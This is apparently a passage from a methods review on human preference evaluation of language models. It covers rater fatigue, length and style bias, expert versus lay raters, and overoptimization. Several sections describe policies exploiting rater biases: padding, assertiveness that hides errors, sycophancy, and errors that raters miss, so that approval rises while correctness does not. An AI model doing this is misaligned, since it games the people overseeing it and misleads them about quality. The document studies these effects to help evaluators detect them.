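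Tired raters may also use a chatbot to do the work. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) excluded people whose written reasons appeared AI-generated and anyone who spent less than 30 seconds per comparison. If several raters asked the same chatbot which answer to choose, their judgments would share its biases.

Excluding raters who work too fast can change the result a lot. In *ProactBench* (2026), eight raters compared a model's ordinary answers with answers it wrote after seeing the grading criteria. One rater took a median of 20 seconds per pair and preferred the answers written with the criteria in only 4 of 20 pairs. Removing that rater raised the win rate for those answers from 79.9% to 89.5%. Random guessing would favor them 4 or fewer times out of 20 less than 1% of the time, so this rater was probably following a shortcut or had different tastes.

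The researchers set their 60-second minimum before collecting the data, so they could not have picked it after seeing which limit gave the result they wanted. The right limit depends on the material. The median judgment in *PERSONAJUDGE* took about 48 seconds of active time. In the short-story study, the fastest reader was a professional, and removing that person changed the results no more than removing some of the slower readers.

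### Planning the sessions

The simplest protection against drift is to mix all the checkpoints together in random order in every session. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked passages they found annoying in research papers. One annotator's rate for 2026 papers rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in a second batch labeled on a different day, but was flat within each batch. Because passages from all groups of papers appeared in random order, the shift affected every group and distorted comparisons between them less.

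Mixing does not stop raters from using length as a shortcut, because the checkpoint with longer answers benefits in every session. Teams also need to limit rater fatigue. The evidence doesn't establish a best session length for comparing answers, and a limit based on the number of pairs could mean 20 minutes for short answers or nearly two hours for stories. Letting raters choose their own breaks is reasonable given the mammography results. Stiennon and colleagues paid labelers by the hour regardless of how many comparisons they made, which removed one incentive to rush.

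*SIPO* (2025) combined several of these safeguards in a side-by-side study of images. It randomized which side each image appeared on and the order of the 200 comparisons for each group of raters, allowed breaks, and discarded responses from people who almost always chose the same side. *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (2016) lists one such rater, who chose the left image 90 times out of 90. Its method flagged only 6 of 346 people for favoring a side in a text-comparison task.

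Showing raters the same pair twice can reveal when they become less consistent. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of paintings, repeated 30 pairs for each rater, with at least 10 other pairs between showings. It also checked for contradictions, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Thirty repeats are too few to measure one person precisely, since a rater who is consistent on 80% of them has a 95% confidence interval of about 14 percentage points either way. Pooling repeats across the panel and comparing early ones with late ones in each session would give a more useful measure of fatigue.

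Stiennon and colleagues checked for drift throughout their project by repeating one type of comparison. Most batches included comparisons between human-written reference summaries and summaries from the supervised baseline, a model trained only to imitate human-written summaries. If the rate at which labelers preferred one to the other changed over time, their standards had probably changed. The rate stayed roughly constant, within noise. The team also gave all labelers a shared set of comparisons, which made up 10–20% of each labeler's work, to monitor agreement and give feedback.

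A check like this can miss substantial drift if it includes too few comparisons. With 200 of these comparisons in each of two batches, a team could reliably detect only changes of about 16 points or more in the preference rate. With 1,000 in each, it could detect changes of about 7 points. The project also trained several supervised baselines, and switching baselines could itself change the rate, so a team copying the method should use the same one throughout.

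The check also detects a change in labelers' taste only if it affects how they judge the chosen pair. For example, labelers who had come to like padding more would barely change the rate if neither set of summaries was padded. A team worried about padding could reissue the padded and unpadded pairs suggested earlier as a second fixed comparison.

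## Experiments on length and style

Tired raters may choose the longer answer as a shortcut, but length can also sway attentive raters. Some researchers have measured the effect of length by changing how long the answers are. Others have used statistics to estimate how people would have voted if the lengths had been equal. The two approaches can give quite different results.

### Making the weaker answer longer

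In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 practicing lawyers judged legal work written by a language model, such as memos and contract clauses. The researchers varied its quality by telling the model to write at an excellent, good or intermediate level on six dimensions, including precision, analytical depth and completeness. In 1,530 comparisons, the lawyers preferred the answer intended to be better 66.9% of the time.

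That answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs, so the lawyers could have been responding to either quality or length. To find out which, Yang and colleagues kept each excellent answer and had the model rewrite the weaker one to a new target length:

new length = 2 × excellent answer's length − weaker answer's old length

For example, if the excellent answer had 1,500 words and the weaker one 1,100, the new version of the weaker answer would have about 1,900, making it the longer one by the same 400 words. Twelve of the lawyers judged 300 of their original pairs again with the weaker answers lengthened this way.

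| Comparison | Pairs | Excellent answer preferred, original lengths | Excellent answer preferred, lengths reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent vs. intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent vs. good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

The overall drop was 26.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.3 to 41.1. If all the judgments had been independent, the interval would have extended about 7.6 points in each direction, about half as far. The reversal evidently affected some lawyers much more than others, and the 300 pairs provide about as much information as 80 independent pairs would.

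The lawyers may not have read everything closely. In half of the original pairs, one answer was longer than the other by about 600 words or more, and those extra words alone would take over two minutes to read at 250 words a minute. The median comparison took 1.9 minutes. Each lawyer saw the same three answers in three different pairings, so later comparisons needed less reading, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the lawyers may have been fast partly because they took shortcuts, such as favoring the longer answer.

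### How much of the preference was length

Yang and colleagues split the preference into a part associated with length, L, and a remainder, Q. They assume that reversing the lengths changes only the sign of L:

original win rate = 50% + Q + L

reversed win rate = 50% + Q − L

Half the difference between the two win rates gives L, and their average minus 50% gives Q.

| Part | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
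|---|---|---|
| Length (L) | 13.3 points | 5.7 to 20.5 |
| Remainder (Q) | 7.0 points | 0.7 to 13.2 |

By this estimate, length accounts for about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage, with a wide interval of about 44% to 94%. The model also implies that the excellent answers would win 57% of comparisons at equal length, but the lawyers never judged length-matched pairs.

L can reflect differences in content as well as bias toward length. A lawyer who prefers a longer memo because it covers an exception that a shorter one leaves out is judging its content. When the weaker answer becomes the longer one, it may gain the same kind of content, and L then includes the value of that content. The researchers varied six dimensions, including completeness, so the answers had some built-in link between length and quality.

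The rewriting may also have changed the weaker answers in ways that don't fit the model. Suppose the language model reached its word target by adding filler, which made the weaker answers 10 points worse. L would then really be 18.3 and Q only 2.0. If the new versions were instead 10 points better for some reason unrelated to their length, L would be 8.3 and Q would be 12.0.

Separating padding from useful content takes two kinds of edits. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tests LLM judges on two kinds of pairs: an answer and a version expanded with filler, and a complete answer and a truncated one. A judge who cares only about length picks the longer answer both times, while one who cares about content picks the complete answer but doesn't reward the filler. Claude, one of the five judges, chose the complete answer 96% of the time and slightly preferred answers without filler, while a Llama model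 clearly favored filler. A team could test human judges with the same two kinds of pairs.

The length reversal also complicates Yang and colleagues' main result, that direct comparisons identify the better answer more often than checklist scoring does. Checklist scoring identified it 54.2% of the time, well below the 66.9% for direct comparisons but close to the model's estimate of 57% for comparisons at equal length. Checklist scores may have their own link to length, so the contrast isn't entirely fair.

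### Adjusting for length with statistics

Most evaluators adjust votes they already have, because rewriting answers and collecting new judgments is expensive. Stiennon and colleagues did this by adding a term for length to the Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds that A is preferred = θ_A − θ_B + γ × log(length of A / length of B)

Each θ is the strength of one policy, and γ measures how much labelers favor longer summaries. The team estimated these values from the labelers' choices, then set the length term to zero, as if the two summaries were equally long, and converted the result back into a win rate.

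This correction cut the policy's win rate by about 5 points, from roughly 70% to 65%. The log-odds fell from 0.85 to 0.62, so length accounts for 0.23 of the log-odds in the regression. If the policy's summaries were 20% longer on average, the length coefficient γ would be about 1.25. Length also explained about a third of the gap between the larger policy and a model of the same size trained only to imitate human summaries.

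On these figures, length accounts for about a quarter of the policy's advantage over human-written summaries, compared with two-thirds of the lawyers' preference. The studies used very different raters and materials. Stiennon and colleagues used only posts whose human-written summaries had 24 to 48 tokens (very roughly 18 to 36 words), partly to limit the effect of length, and listed conciseness among the qualities labelers should consider. The studies also measured the effect of length differently, and a regression depends on assumptions that deliberately changing the length can avoid.

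One is that length varies separately from the model being tested. The regression learns about length from pairs in which the better model's answer is sometimes longer and sometimes shorter. Only about 11 of the 1,530 original pairs in *JudgmentBench* had a shorter answer that was intended to be better. An analyst would have had to rely on the size of the gap instead, which would probably have been misleading:

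| Difference in length | Better answer preferred |
|---|---|
| 3–337 words | 64.0% |
| 337–595 words | 67.1% |
| 596–961 words | 70.7% |
| 962–3,171 words | 65.7% |

Preference did not rise reliably with the difference in length, and the better answer still won 64% of the pairs closest in length. An analyst with only these votes might have concluded that length hardly mattered and estimated the win rate at equal length to be in the mid-60s, well above the 57% implied by the reversal. Yang and colleagues suggest that the lawyers responded more to which answer was longer than to how much longer it was.

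*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) includes a test of reward models in which the sentences in each pair differ only in a pronoun. Changing the pronoun always changes the length by the same amount, so a regression can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the pronoun.

Even when an adjustment is possible, it can be expensive. For two models, the number of judgments needed for a given precision is multiplied by roughly

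1 + (average log length ratio / its standard deviation)²

If the log ratios of answer length follow a bell curve and the new policy writes the longer answer in 84% of pairs, the average log ratio is one standard deviation from zero. Detecting a 5-point margin would then take about 2,100 judgments instead of 1,050. If the new policy writes the longer answer in 98% of pairs, the same test would take about 5,250.

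The regression also assumes that length isn't a result of quality, which can make its estimates misleading. In a study by Stiennon and colleagues, labelers gave the first three sentences of news articles an average of 6.23 on a 7-point scale and the news sites' own highlights 5.54. The opening sentences were about 50% longer. A regression predicted that they would score 5.68 if cut to the highlights' length, which attributes about 80% of the gap to length.

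The researchers then read 143 of these judgments. In 20, labelers had preferred the opening sentences by at least 3 points. The highlights left out a key point in 13 of those 20 cases and included information that wasn't in the article in 10. Without the 20 cases, the 0.69-point gap would have been about 0.5 points smaller. Length and these faults each seem to explain most of the gap, so the length correction probably removed some real differences in quality.

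A simpler check is to look only at pairs in which the new model's answer isn't longer. *SAGA* (2026) trains models for Nordic languages with an automatic reward that includes a measure of sentence complexity, which a model could raise by writing more. Its continuations were longer on average than the base model's. When native speakers judged them, they preferred the trained model about as often in the pairs where its text was no longer than the base model's:

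| Language | All pairs | Trained model's text not longer |
|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 78% of 48 pairs | 77% of 19 pairs |
| Danish | 70% of 42 pairs | 76% of 14 pairs |

These win rates exclude ties. The result is evidence that length isn't the whole explanation, but with 14 or 19 pairs, each rate is uncertain by around 20 percentage points either way. Pairs in which a usually wordy model wrote a short response may also be unusual in other ways, such as having simpler prompts.

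### Style controls on leaderboards

Chatbot Arena's operators published a similar adjustment, called style control, in August 2024. It adds terms for answer length and formatting, including headers, bold text and lists, to the Bradley-Terry model. The resulting ranking estimates how models would compare if their answers matched on those features. AlpacaEval, a leaderboard that uses an LLM judge, has a length-controlled version that likewise predicts which answers the judge would prefer if they were equally long.

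These controls make it harder for a developer to raise a model's leaderboard rank by making answers longer or adding bullet points. But they rest on the same assumptions as the summarization team's regression, and can remove credit for real quality when the user needed a list or a longer explanation. They also correct only for the features included in them, so a policy that learns to flatter users or sound more certain could keep its whole advantage.

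An average correction can also be wrong for a particular policy. If Arena voters reward length on open-ended questions and dislike it on simple ones, the leaderboard's single length coefficient will fall between the two effects. A team testing one policy on one kind of prompt needs to estimate the effect of length from its own raters and prompts.

### Why studies disagree about length

Other human evaluations have found smaller effects, or none. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) compared 30 models' answers in 10 Indian languages, with three people judging each of 21,690 pairs. People slightly favored longer answers, and this preference grew with the gap in length up to 100 words, then weakened. The researchers suspect that very long answers in these languages often contained gibberish. The models ranged from weak to strong, and the analysis didn't adjust for quality, so some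 of the preference may have come from better models writing more.

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) found no sign of a length preference. Their raters chose between answers that a single 7-billion-parameter model had written to the same instruction, and the preferred and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words. If the two answers in a pair typically differed by 20 words, raters who picked the longer one 55% of the time would have made the preferred answers 2 words longer on average. That difference would probably have been visible with about 1,800 judgments.

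When people instead rated answers one at a time on a 7-point scale, higher-rated answers weren't longer either. Bansal and colleagues caution that their result doesn't mean people never prefer longer answers.

| Study | Answers compared | Length | Apparent effect of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | One model's answers to general instructions | About 50 words | None found |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries of Reddit posts | References of 24–48 tokens | About 5 points |
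| Watts and colleagues | Answers from 30 models | Up to 300 words | Slight preference for longer |
| Yang and colleagues | Legal work at three quality levels | Median gap of about 600 words | About 13 points |

The range of lengths doesn't seem to fully explain why length mattered in some experiments and not others. Bansal and colleagues capped answers at 128 tokens, which left little room for large differences in length, but length mattered for the summaries, which were even shorter. Larger differences in length also didn't reliably produce stronger preferences among the lawyers.

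Bansal and colleagues found no effect in either ratings or direct comparisons, so the question format doesn't explain the null result. The format could matter elsewhere, since the two formats led to different verdicts on 58% of pairs in the same study, counting ties. The researchers' reading of individual cases suggests that people rated denser answers higher but gave more weight to accuracy when comparing two answers side by side.

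The effect of length on ratings seems to depend on the task. Extra words in a short summary can add missing details, and legal readers may expect a thorough memo to be long, but an extra sentence in a 50-word answer to an everyday question may add nothing. Hosking and colleagues found that people rated longer answers higher only until repetition became a problem.

The reason one answer is longer also matters. When a single model writes both answers, the difference in length is partly due to chance and is a weak sign of quality. When two models differ in both length and ability, raters can learn that longer answers tend to be better, and an analyst can mistake a preference for the better model for a preference for length. No study here varied one of these factors while holding the others fixed, so this explanation is tentative.

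Comparing two checkpoints is more like comparing two different models. If training has made one checkpoint consistently wordier, its response will be longer in nearly every pair, so the lack of a length effect in *Peering Through Preferences* is only weak evidence that length isn't affecting the judgments.

### Confident answers and missed errors

Tone can also affect what raters notice. Hosking and colleagues gave five language models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or assertively. Crowdworkers, who were told to check facts with Wikipedia or Google, missed more factual errors in the assertive answers. The researchers marked a smaller set of answers themselves.

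| Requested tone | Answers with factual errors, per crowdworkers | Answers with factual errors, per researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers and the researchers ranked the tones in opposite orders. The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, while the researchers found the most in those same answers. An evaluator who relied on the crowdworkers would have concluded that asking for an assertive tone made the models more accurate.

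The researchers' percentages match counts of 6 out of 48, 12 out of 59 and 14 out of 57, so the apparent rise in real errors could be chance. The gap between crowdworkers and researchers on assertive answers is much too large to be chance. However, the cautious answers differed in length as well as tone. They tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

Crowdworkers also overlooked repetition, one of the flaws that padding introduces. They marked it in 1.2% of assertive answers, while the researchers marked it in 10.5%. For answers written without instructions about tone, the figures were closer, at 3.2% and 5.1%. The researchers' figures are again based on only a few answers.

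Raters may notice an error without it affecting their overall verdict. In a separate experiment, Hosking and colleagues estimated that refusing to answer lowered overall quality scores the most, while factual errors and misrepresenting the request lowered them much less. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68, though this may be because good answers sound more assertive.

Asking people to look for specific errors before giving an overall score made their scores reflect those errors more closely. This could help a panel give accuracy more weight, but only for the errors its members find.

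### When optimization changes length and style

These preferences are a particular problem for checks on overoptimization because training can exploit them. Stiennon and colleagues report that their policies wrote longer summaries than the human references because labelers preferred longer ones within the length limit. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, a model trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than a competing model, Command, at the same level of rated quality. They call this evidence preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

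Optimization doesn't always lengthen answers. In AlpacaFarm, the policy's answers became shorter as reinforcement learning continued. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found length bias in every reward model it tested, but not always in the same direction. Some newer models, trained on data chosen to remove the preference for long answers, favored concise wrong answers over correct ones. A policy trained against one of them might learn to leave things out.

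People's ability to catch such a flaw depends on whether they share the reward model's preference. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested this with pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. A language model rewrote each answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both versions had been rewritten. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

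Averaged over the five features, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's preferences and +0.36 with those of a strong reward model. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. These raters would probably prefer a policy less if it learned to be vague, so a human check would have a good chance of exposing the problem.

On list formatting, by contrast, reward models and people disagreed on only about 15% of pairs, because both usually preferred the list. In the human choices used to train the reward models, people had picked the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer contained one. If a policy turned every answer into a list, including answers that read better as prose, these raters would be unlikely to mark it down.

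The participants in this experiment made at most three judgments per feature and had to explain each one in writing. Most of the questions were short. People who judge hundreds of long answers may be less likely to notice filler, so a preference that these participants resisted could still affect an ordinary panel.

Replacing people with an LLM judge may not reduce the bias toward long responses. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which tests LLM judges in four languages, found that GPT-4o-mini favored longer responses 11.3 points more than people did, while two smaller models favored them about 2 points less than people did. Watts and colleagues found that GPT-4 favored long answers slightly less than their human raters did. Whether an LLM judge favors length more or less than people do depends on the judge and the raters, so a team has to measure it.

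The length reversal in *JudgmentBench* shows how far a shared preference could distort a check for overoptimization. Comparing a shorter, better answer with a longer, worse one is much like comparing a good early checkpoint with an overoptimized later one. The lawyers preferred the longer answer in 56.3% of 300 judgments. An evaluator who treated those judgments as independent would have reported a statistically significant improvement. Accounting for the fact that they came from only 12 lawyers would remove that significance, but the estimate would still favor the answer intended to be worse.

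The distortion depends on how often the worse policy writes the longer answer. Suppose raters respond only to which answer is longer, and take the lawyers' estimates of 7.0 points for quality and 13.3 for length at face value, with none of the length part reflecting real quality. If the worse policy's answer is longer in a share s of pairs, then

its win rate = 50% − 7.0 + 13.3 × (2s − 1)

| Pairs in which the worse policy's answer is longer | Its win rate |
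|---|---|
| 50% | 43% |
| 76% | 50% |
| 90% | 54% |
| 100% | 56% |

A policy that is worse by 7 points would therefore appear equal if its answers were longer in about three-quarters of pairs, and better if they were longer in more. The exact threshold won't apply to other raters and tasks, but a team can count how often each checkpoint writes the longer answer before collecting votes. If the split is far from even, the team can include some pairs with the lengths reversed, or sample several answers per prompt and compare ones of similar length. The drawback of matching lengths is that a win rate based on a wordy policy's shortest answers doesn't reflect what its users will usually see.

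## Comparisons of expert and lay raters

The lawyers who favored longer answers were judging work in their own field, so professional training doesn't guarantee a sound comparison. Training might still help experts agree with each other more often than lay raters do, notice different faults, or reach more accurate verdicts. A study can support one of these claims without supporting the others.

### Empathy and emotional support

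*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth et al., 2025) compared three communication experts with crowdworkers. The raters judged 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. They answered 21 questions in all, such as how much the supporter validated the other person's emotions.

In 48% of the conversations containing a response that the experts called dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding. No two experts disagreed this way. The 48% comes from a set of 50 conversations, most of which had only a few crowdworkers each, and the chance that at least one crowdworker will differ from the experts rises with the number of crowdworkers. If three crowdworkers rated each conversation independently, the figure would reach 48% even if each had only about a one in five chance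 of seeing validation or understanding where the experts saw dismissiveness.

The median weighted kappa between two experts was 0.58. It was 0.33 between the crowd's average rating and the experts' median rating in the results for the individual questions, although the paper's discussion gives 0.20. Some of the experts' agreement may come from a shared background, since all three co-wrote the study and one had trained with another.

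Crowdworkers also gave higher average scores than experts on 18 of the 21 questions. This generosity would affect a comparison of two answers only if it raised one score more than the other. The 48% result suggests that some crowdworkers were especially generous to dismissive answers.

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-5.6's replies to Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. The model replied to each post in its default style, as a friend, and as a therapist. Two raters with clinical training judged 60 replies, and 94 lay adults judged 90, with about three per reply. Both groups looked for soothing, reframing (offering another way to see the situation) and endorsing (agreeing with the poster's account of events or moral judgment of other people).

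| Behavior | Two experts | Two lay raters | Lay average and expert average | Expert-confirmed cases found by lay majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 86% |
| Reframing | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 67% |
| Endorsing | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.41 | 60% |

The agreement figures are weighted kappas, except in the lay column, which uses the intraclass correlation, a closely related measure where 1 also means perfect agreement. Experts agreed with each other more than lay raters did on every behavior, but their agreement on endorsing was modest and the estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64.

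The lay raters' average score for endorsing agreed with the experts' average about as closely as the two experts agreed with each other. This suggests that a lay panel can catch some of what its members miss individually. It doesn't show that one lay rater is as good as one expert, because averaging removes some individual error. The lay majority still missed 12 of the 30 cases of endorsing that both experts had marked.

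Replies written as a friend endorsed more than replies written as a therapist, yet lay raters found the two about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. Chi and colleagues call this a blind spot in preference-based evaluations. But the experts recorded only behaviors, not helpfulness, so they might have found the replies equally helpful too. Endorsing can also be the right response, for example when someone has been treated unfairly.

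### Agreement on hard cases

Expert agreement can fall sharply on harder material. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) asked five political scientists to give texts yes-or-no labels. Two of them labeled 20 texts for climate security, and three labeled 20 for fiscal policy. In each set, 13 language models had mostly agreed on half the texts and split on the other half. Nakamura, Tan and Yean, all PhD students, labeled the same texts, as did a group of crowdworkers.

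| Raters compared | Texts on which models agreed | Texts that divided models |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 93% | 60% |
| Two students | 93% | 60% |
| Two crowdworkers | 60% | 66% |
| Expert and student | 90% | 56% |
| Expert and crowdworker | 68% | 66% |

On the easier texts, the experts agreed far more often than the crowdworkers. On the harder ones that advantage disappeared, and the experts agreed only slightly more often than the 50% expected by chance. Each figure comes from just 20 texts, so the small differences in the last column mean little, but the fall from 93% to 60% is too large to dismiss.

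Checkpoints from the same training run are hard to tell apart, so a team that wants to rely on expert agreement should measure that agreement on the pairs it needs to judge.

When Nakamura and colleagues clarified the guidelines for one task, agreement among the three students also rose, from 0.27 to 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. The students were relabeling texts they had already seen, which may account for part of the rise.

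### Different faults and different tastes

In creative writing, experts and lay readers have reached opposite judgments of the same text. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* describes a study in which 28 people from graduate creative-writing programs and 516 college-educated general readers compared pairs of short passages in the style of famous authors, one written by a person and the other by a chatbot. Three trained readers and 19 general readers judged the writing quality of each of 150 pairs.

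The published odds ratios imply that the trained readers preferred the chatbot's passage about 27% of the time and the general readers about 57%. Agreement between readers (kappa) was 0.41 in the trained group and very low, at 0.08, in the general group. With 2,850 judgments, the general readers' overall preference was still clear. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports majority votes from a study with the same design, in which experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of pairs and lay judges in 44.0%.

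The trained readers tended to reject passages that AI-detection software flagged, partly because those passages contained more clichés. General readers didn't penalize these passages, but they may have noticed the clichés and not minded them. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) also found that readers weigh features of a text differently. One group, made up largely of lay readers, favored accessible prose and a varied vocabulary.

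The trained readers had also written the human passages, although nobody judged their own. Their shared education could have led them to agree with each other and to prefer their colleagues' work. But after the researchers trained the chatbot further on each author's books, the trained readers preferred its passages 58% of the time and general readers 70%. The two panels had disagreed about the model before this training, so a team can't assume that an earlier comparison of experts and lay raters still holds after more training.

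Translation gives better evidence that lay raters miss faults, because a translation can be checked against the original text. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) describes earlier research on 11 languages in which crowdworkers scored machine translations higher than professional translators did and made few corrections. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), crowdworkers gave low rankings to human translations that paraphrased the original, apparently because they preferred literal wording. Professional translators recognized the paraphrases as correct and ranked them above all the machine translations.

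Experts may also notice that something is wrong without identifying it. Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that flattered users, its expert testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style than about sycophancy, which none of them explicitly flagged. Their comments were a useful warning, but a count of their votes might not have explained the problem.

### What expertise does not remove

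Experts in the same field can apply different standards. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses on eight criteria after a 90-minute session to align their scoring. Their intraclass correlations ranged from only 0.09 to 0.30. They disagreed more about responses involving suicidal thoughts than about those involving ADHD.

The lowest figure was for whether a response made the AI's limits clear. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses a 2 out of 5 on this criterion, explaining that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

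These low correlations may overstate how much the psychiatrists would disagree when comparing two answers. The measure counts one psychiatrist's consistent strictness as disagreement, even though a rater who gives both answers a 2 has no preference between them on that criterion. But if optimization added or removed the reminder, the strict psychiatrist's preference could change a great deal while the other's barely changed.

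Experts' standards can also be unstable and hard to put into words. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts in language technology and IT who scored AI-generated business proposals. When experts rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were unchanged, and the rest moved by one point. The published percentages are all multiples of 12.5%, so the sample may have been very small. A one-point change wouldn't necessarily reverse the order of two proposals.

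Lin and colleagues then tried to make a language model reproduce each expert's scores. Adding the expert's stated criteria to basic background information made the model less accurate for seven of the nine experts. The researchers suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't easily express, or that the explanations they gave after scoring were rationalizations. But the model was small and often inaccurate anyway, so it may have used the criteria badly. Still, a team that copies another panel's written guidelines may not reproduce its judgments.

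### Clinicians' preferences and safety ratings

Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Preferred, Not Safer* that preference is a poor guide to clinical safety. They compared clinicians' preferences, not those of patients or other lay people, with the same clinicians' safety ratings. More than 736 clinicians chose between pairs of answers to medical questions and also rated the answers on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy.

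Across about 5,200 comparisons, clinicians rated the answer they preferred as more harmless than the rejected one in 54% of cases, equally harmless in 42%, and less harmless in 4%. When the two harmlessness ratings differed, clinicians preferred the answer they had rated more harmless about 93% of the time. The equivalent figure for accuracy is about 97%.

Choosing the clearer of two equally safe answers is reasonable. The results mainly show that a preference often contains no information about safety, so a team concerned about harm should ask raters about harm separately. Even the close match between preferences and ratings should be treated with some caution, because a clinician who liked an answer may have rated it as safer for that reason.

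### Testing who is closer to the truth

Higher agreement among experts doesn't show that they are closer to the truth, since raters can agree and still be wrong. Comparing lay raters with experts doesn't show it either. Chi and colleagues treated the experts' labels as correct when they calculated how much of the endorsing the lay raters missed, so the lay raters could not outperform the experts.

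A fair comparison of the two panels needs a standard that neither supplied. The deliberately damaged answers suggested earlier would provide one if both panels judged the same mix of damaged and undamaged answers. Researchers should count false alarms as well as missed errors, since a rater who objects to everything will catch every error. Questions with checkable answers, such as whether a program runs correctly, allow a similar test without deliberate damage. For disputed factual claims, an independent checker could consult the sources without knowing which panel had objected.

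When the goal is to help a particular person, that person's experience may be the right standard. In one of the datasets used by Kumar and colleagues, the people seeking support rated how the responses made them feel. On the six questions with such ratings, crowd raters agreed with the support-seekers more (median kappa 0.33) than experts did (0.11).

By that standard, the crowdworkers did better. The researchers caution that crowdworkers and support-seekers may both have inflated their ratings out of politeness, which would make their ratings look more alike. People who feel supported also may not be better off a month later, and only a follow-up study could test which panel predicts that.

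An LLM judge is a poor way to settle disagreements between expert and lay raters. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024) found that lay users agreed with an LLM judge 80% of the time in both dietetics and mental health, more often than subject experts did. Telling the judge to act as an expert increased its agreement with the experts and lowered its agreement with lay users to 76%. Which group the judge agrees with more can therefore depend on its instructions.

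### Opposite verdicts on one model

Suppose optimization makes a health chatbot's answers clearer but introduces a factual error into 40% of them. Raters compare these answers with the starting model's, which have no errors. They prefer the optimized answer 60% of the time when they notice no error and 10% of the time when they notice one. Lay raters notice 20% of the errors and experts notice 80%.

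| Panel | Win rate without an error | Win rate with an error | Overall win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay | 60% | 50% | 56% |
| Expert | 60% | 20% | 44% |

The lay panel reports an improvement where the expert panel reports a decline. Lay approval is especially weak evidence that overoptimization was avoided if lay raters also supplied the training labels, because the reward model may fail to penalize the errors that lay raters miss.

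The overall win rates alone don't show that the experts are right. The same 56% and 44% could arise without any errors if the optimized model used plainer language that lay readers liked and experts didn't. To distinguish the two explanations, the team could have an independent checker find the errors and then calculate win rates separately for answers with and without them. If the panels differ only in their taste for plain language, the gap between their win rates should be about the same for both sets of answers.

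The team could also show lay raters the checker's findings and ask them to choose again. If they responded to errors as other raters do, the optimized model's overall win rate among them would fall to 40%. The team should also point out some correct statements, to check that raters aren't just reacting to having something pointed out.

With 1,000 independent lay judgments and 300 expert ones, measured win rates of 56% and 44% would have 95% confidence intervals of about 53–59% and 38–50%. A test using only the 300 expert judgments would detect a significant decline only about 55% of the time, while a direct test of the 12-point gap between the panels would detect it about 96% of the time. The direct test also avoids treating one significant result and one nonsignificant result as proof that the panels disagree.

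A paper with these results should report each panel's win rate separately, because the combined rate of 53% would mostly reflect the mix of raters. It should also report the gap between the two rates, confidence intervals for the rates and the gap, the number of raters and pairs, and the agreement rates within and between the panels. The methods section should specify who counted as an expert and whether both panels had the same instructions and time.

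If the checker confirmed that 40% of the answers had gained a factual error, the paper could still claim that lay readers preferred the optimized model, but not that the method had avoided overoptimization.

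## When optimization makes raters worse at judging

Most of the calculations so far apply a single rater error rate to both models. That works when the two models make similar mistakes. But a policy trained on what raters approve of may learn to make mistakes that raters miss. Rater error then grows with the optimization that the raters are supposed to check.

### How approval can rise while correctness stays flat

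Suppose raters approve or reject single answers, and each answer is either correct or wrong. Raters can approve a wrong answer or reject a correct one, so

approval rate = share correct + share wrongly approved − share wrongly rejected

where each share is a share of all answers. Comparing two models gives

measured gain = true gain + change in (share wrongly approved − share wrongly rejected)

If raters approve a fixed percentage of wrong answers and reject a fixed percentage of correct ones, the last term can only shrink a true gain, and it is zero when correctness doesn't change. If those percentages change, it can create a gain from nothing:

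| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are correct | 50% | 50% |
| Correct answers that raters approve | 80% | 80% |
| Wrong answers that raters approve | 30% | 50% |
| Overall approval | 55% | 65% |

Approval rises by 10 points although the model is no more accurate. The usual correction for rater error makes this false gain look larger. An analyst who measured the error rates on the first model and assumed they still applied would conclude that correctness had risen from 50% to 70%.

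Agreement between raters is a poor way to detect that they have become worse at judging. If raters err independently, two of them agree on 63% of the first model's answers and 59% of the second's. If they approved 80% of the second model's wrong answers, the same rate as for correct ones, agreement would rise to 68%.

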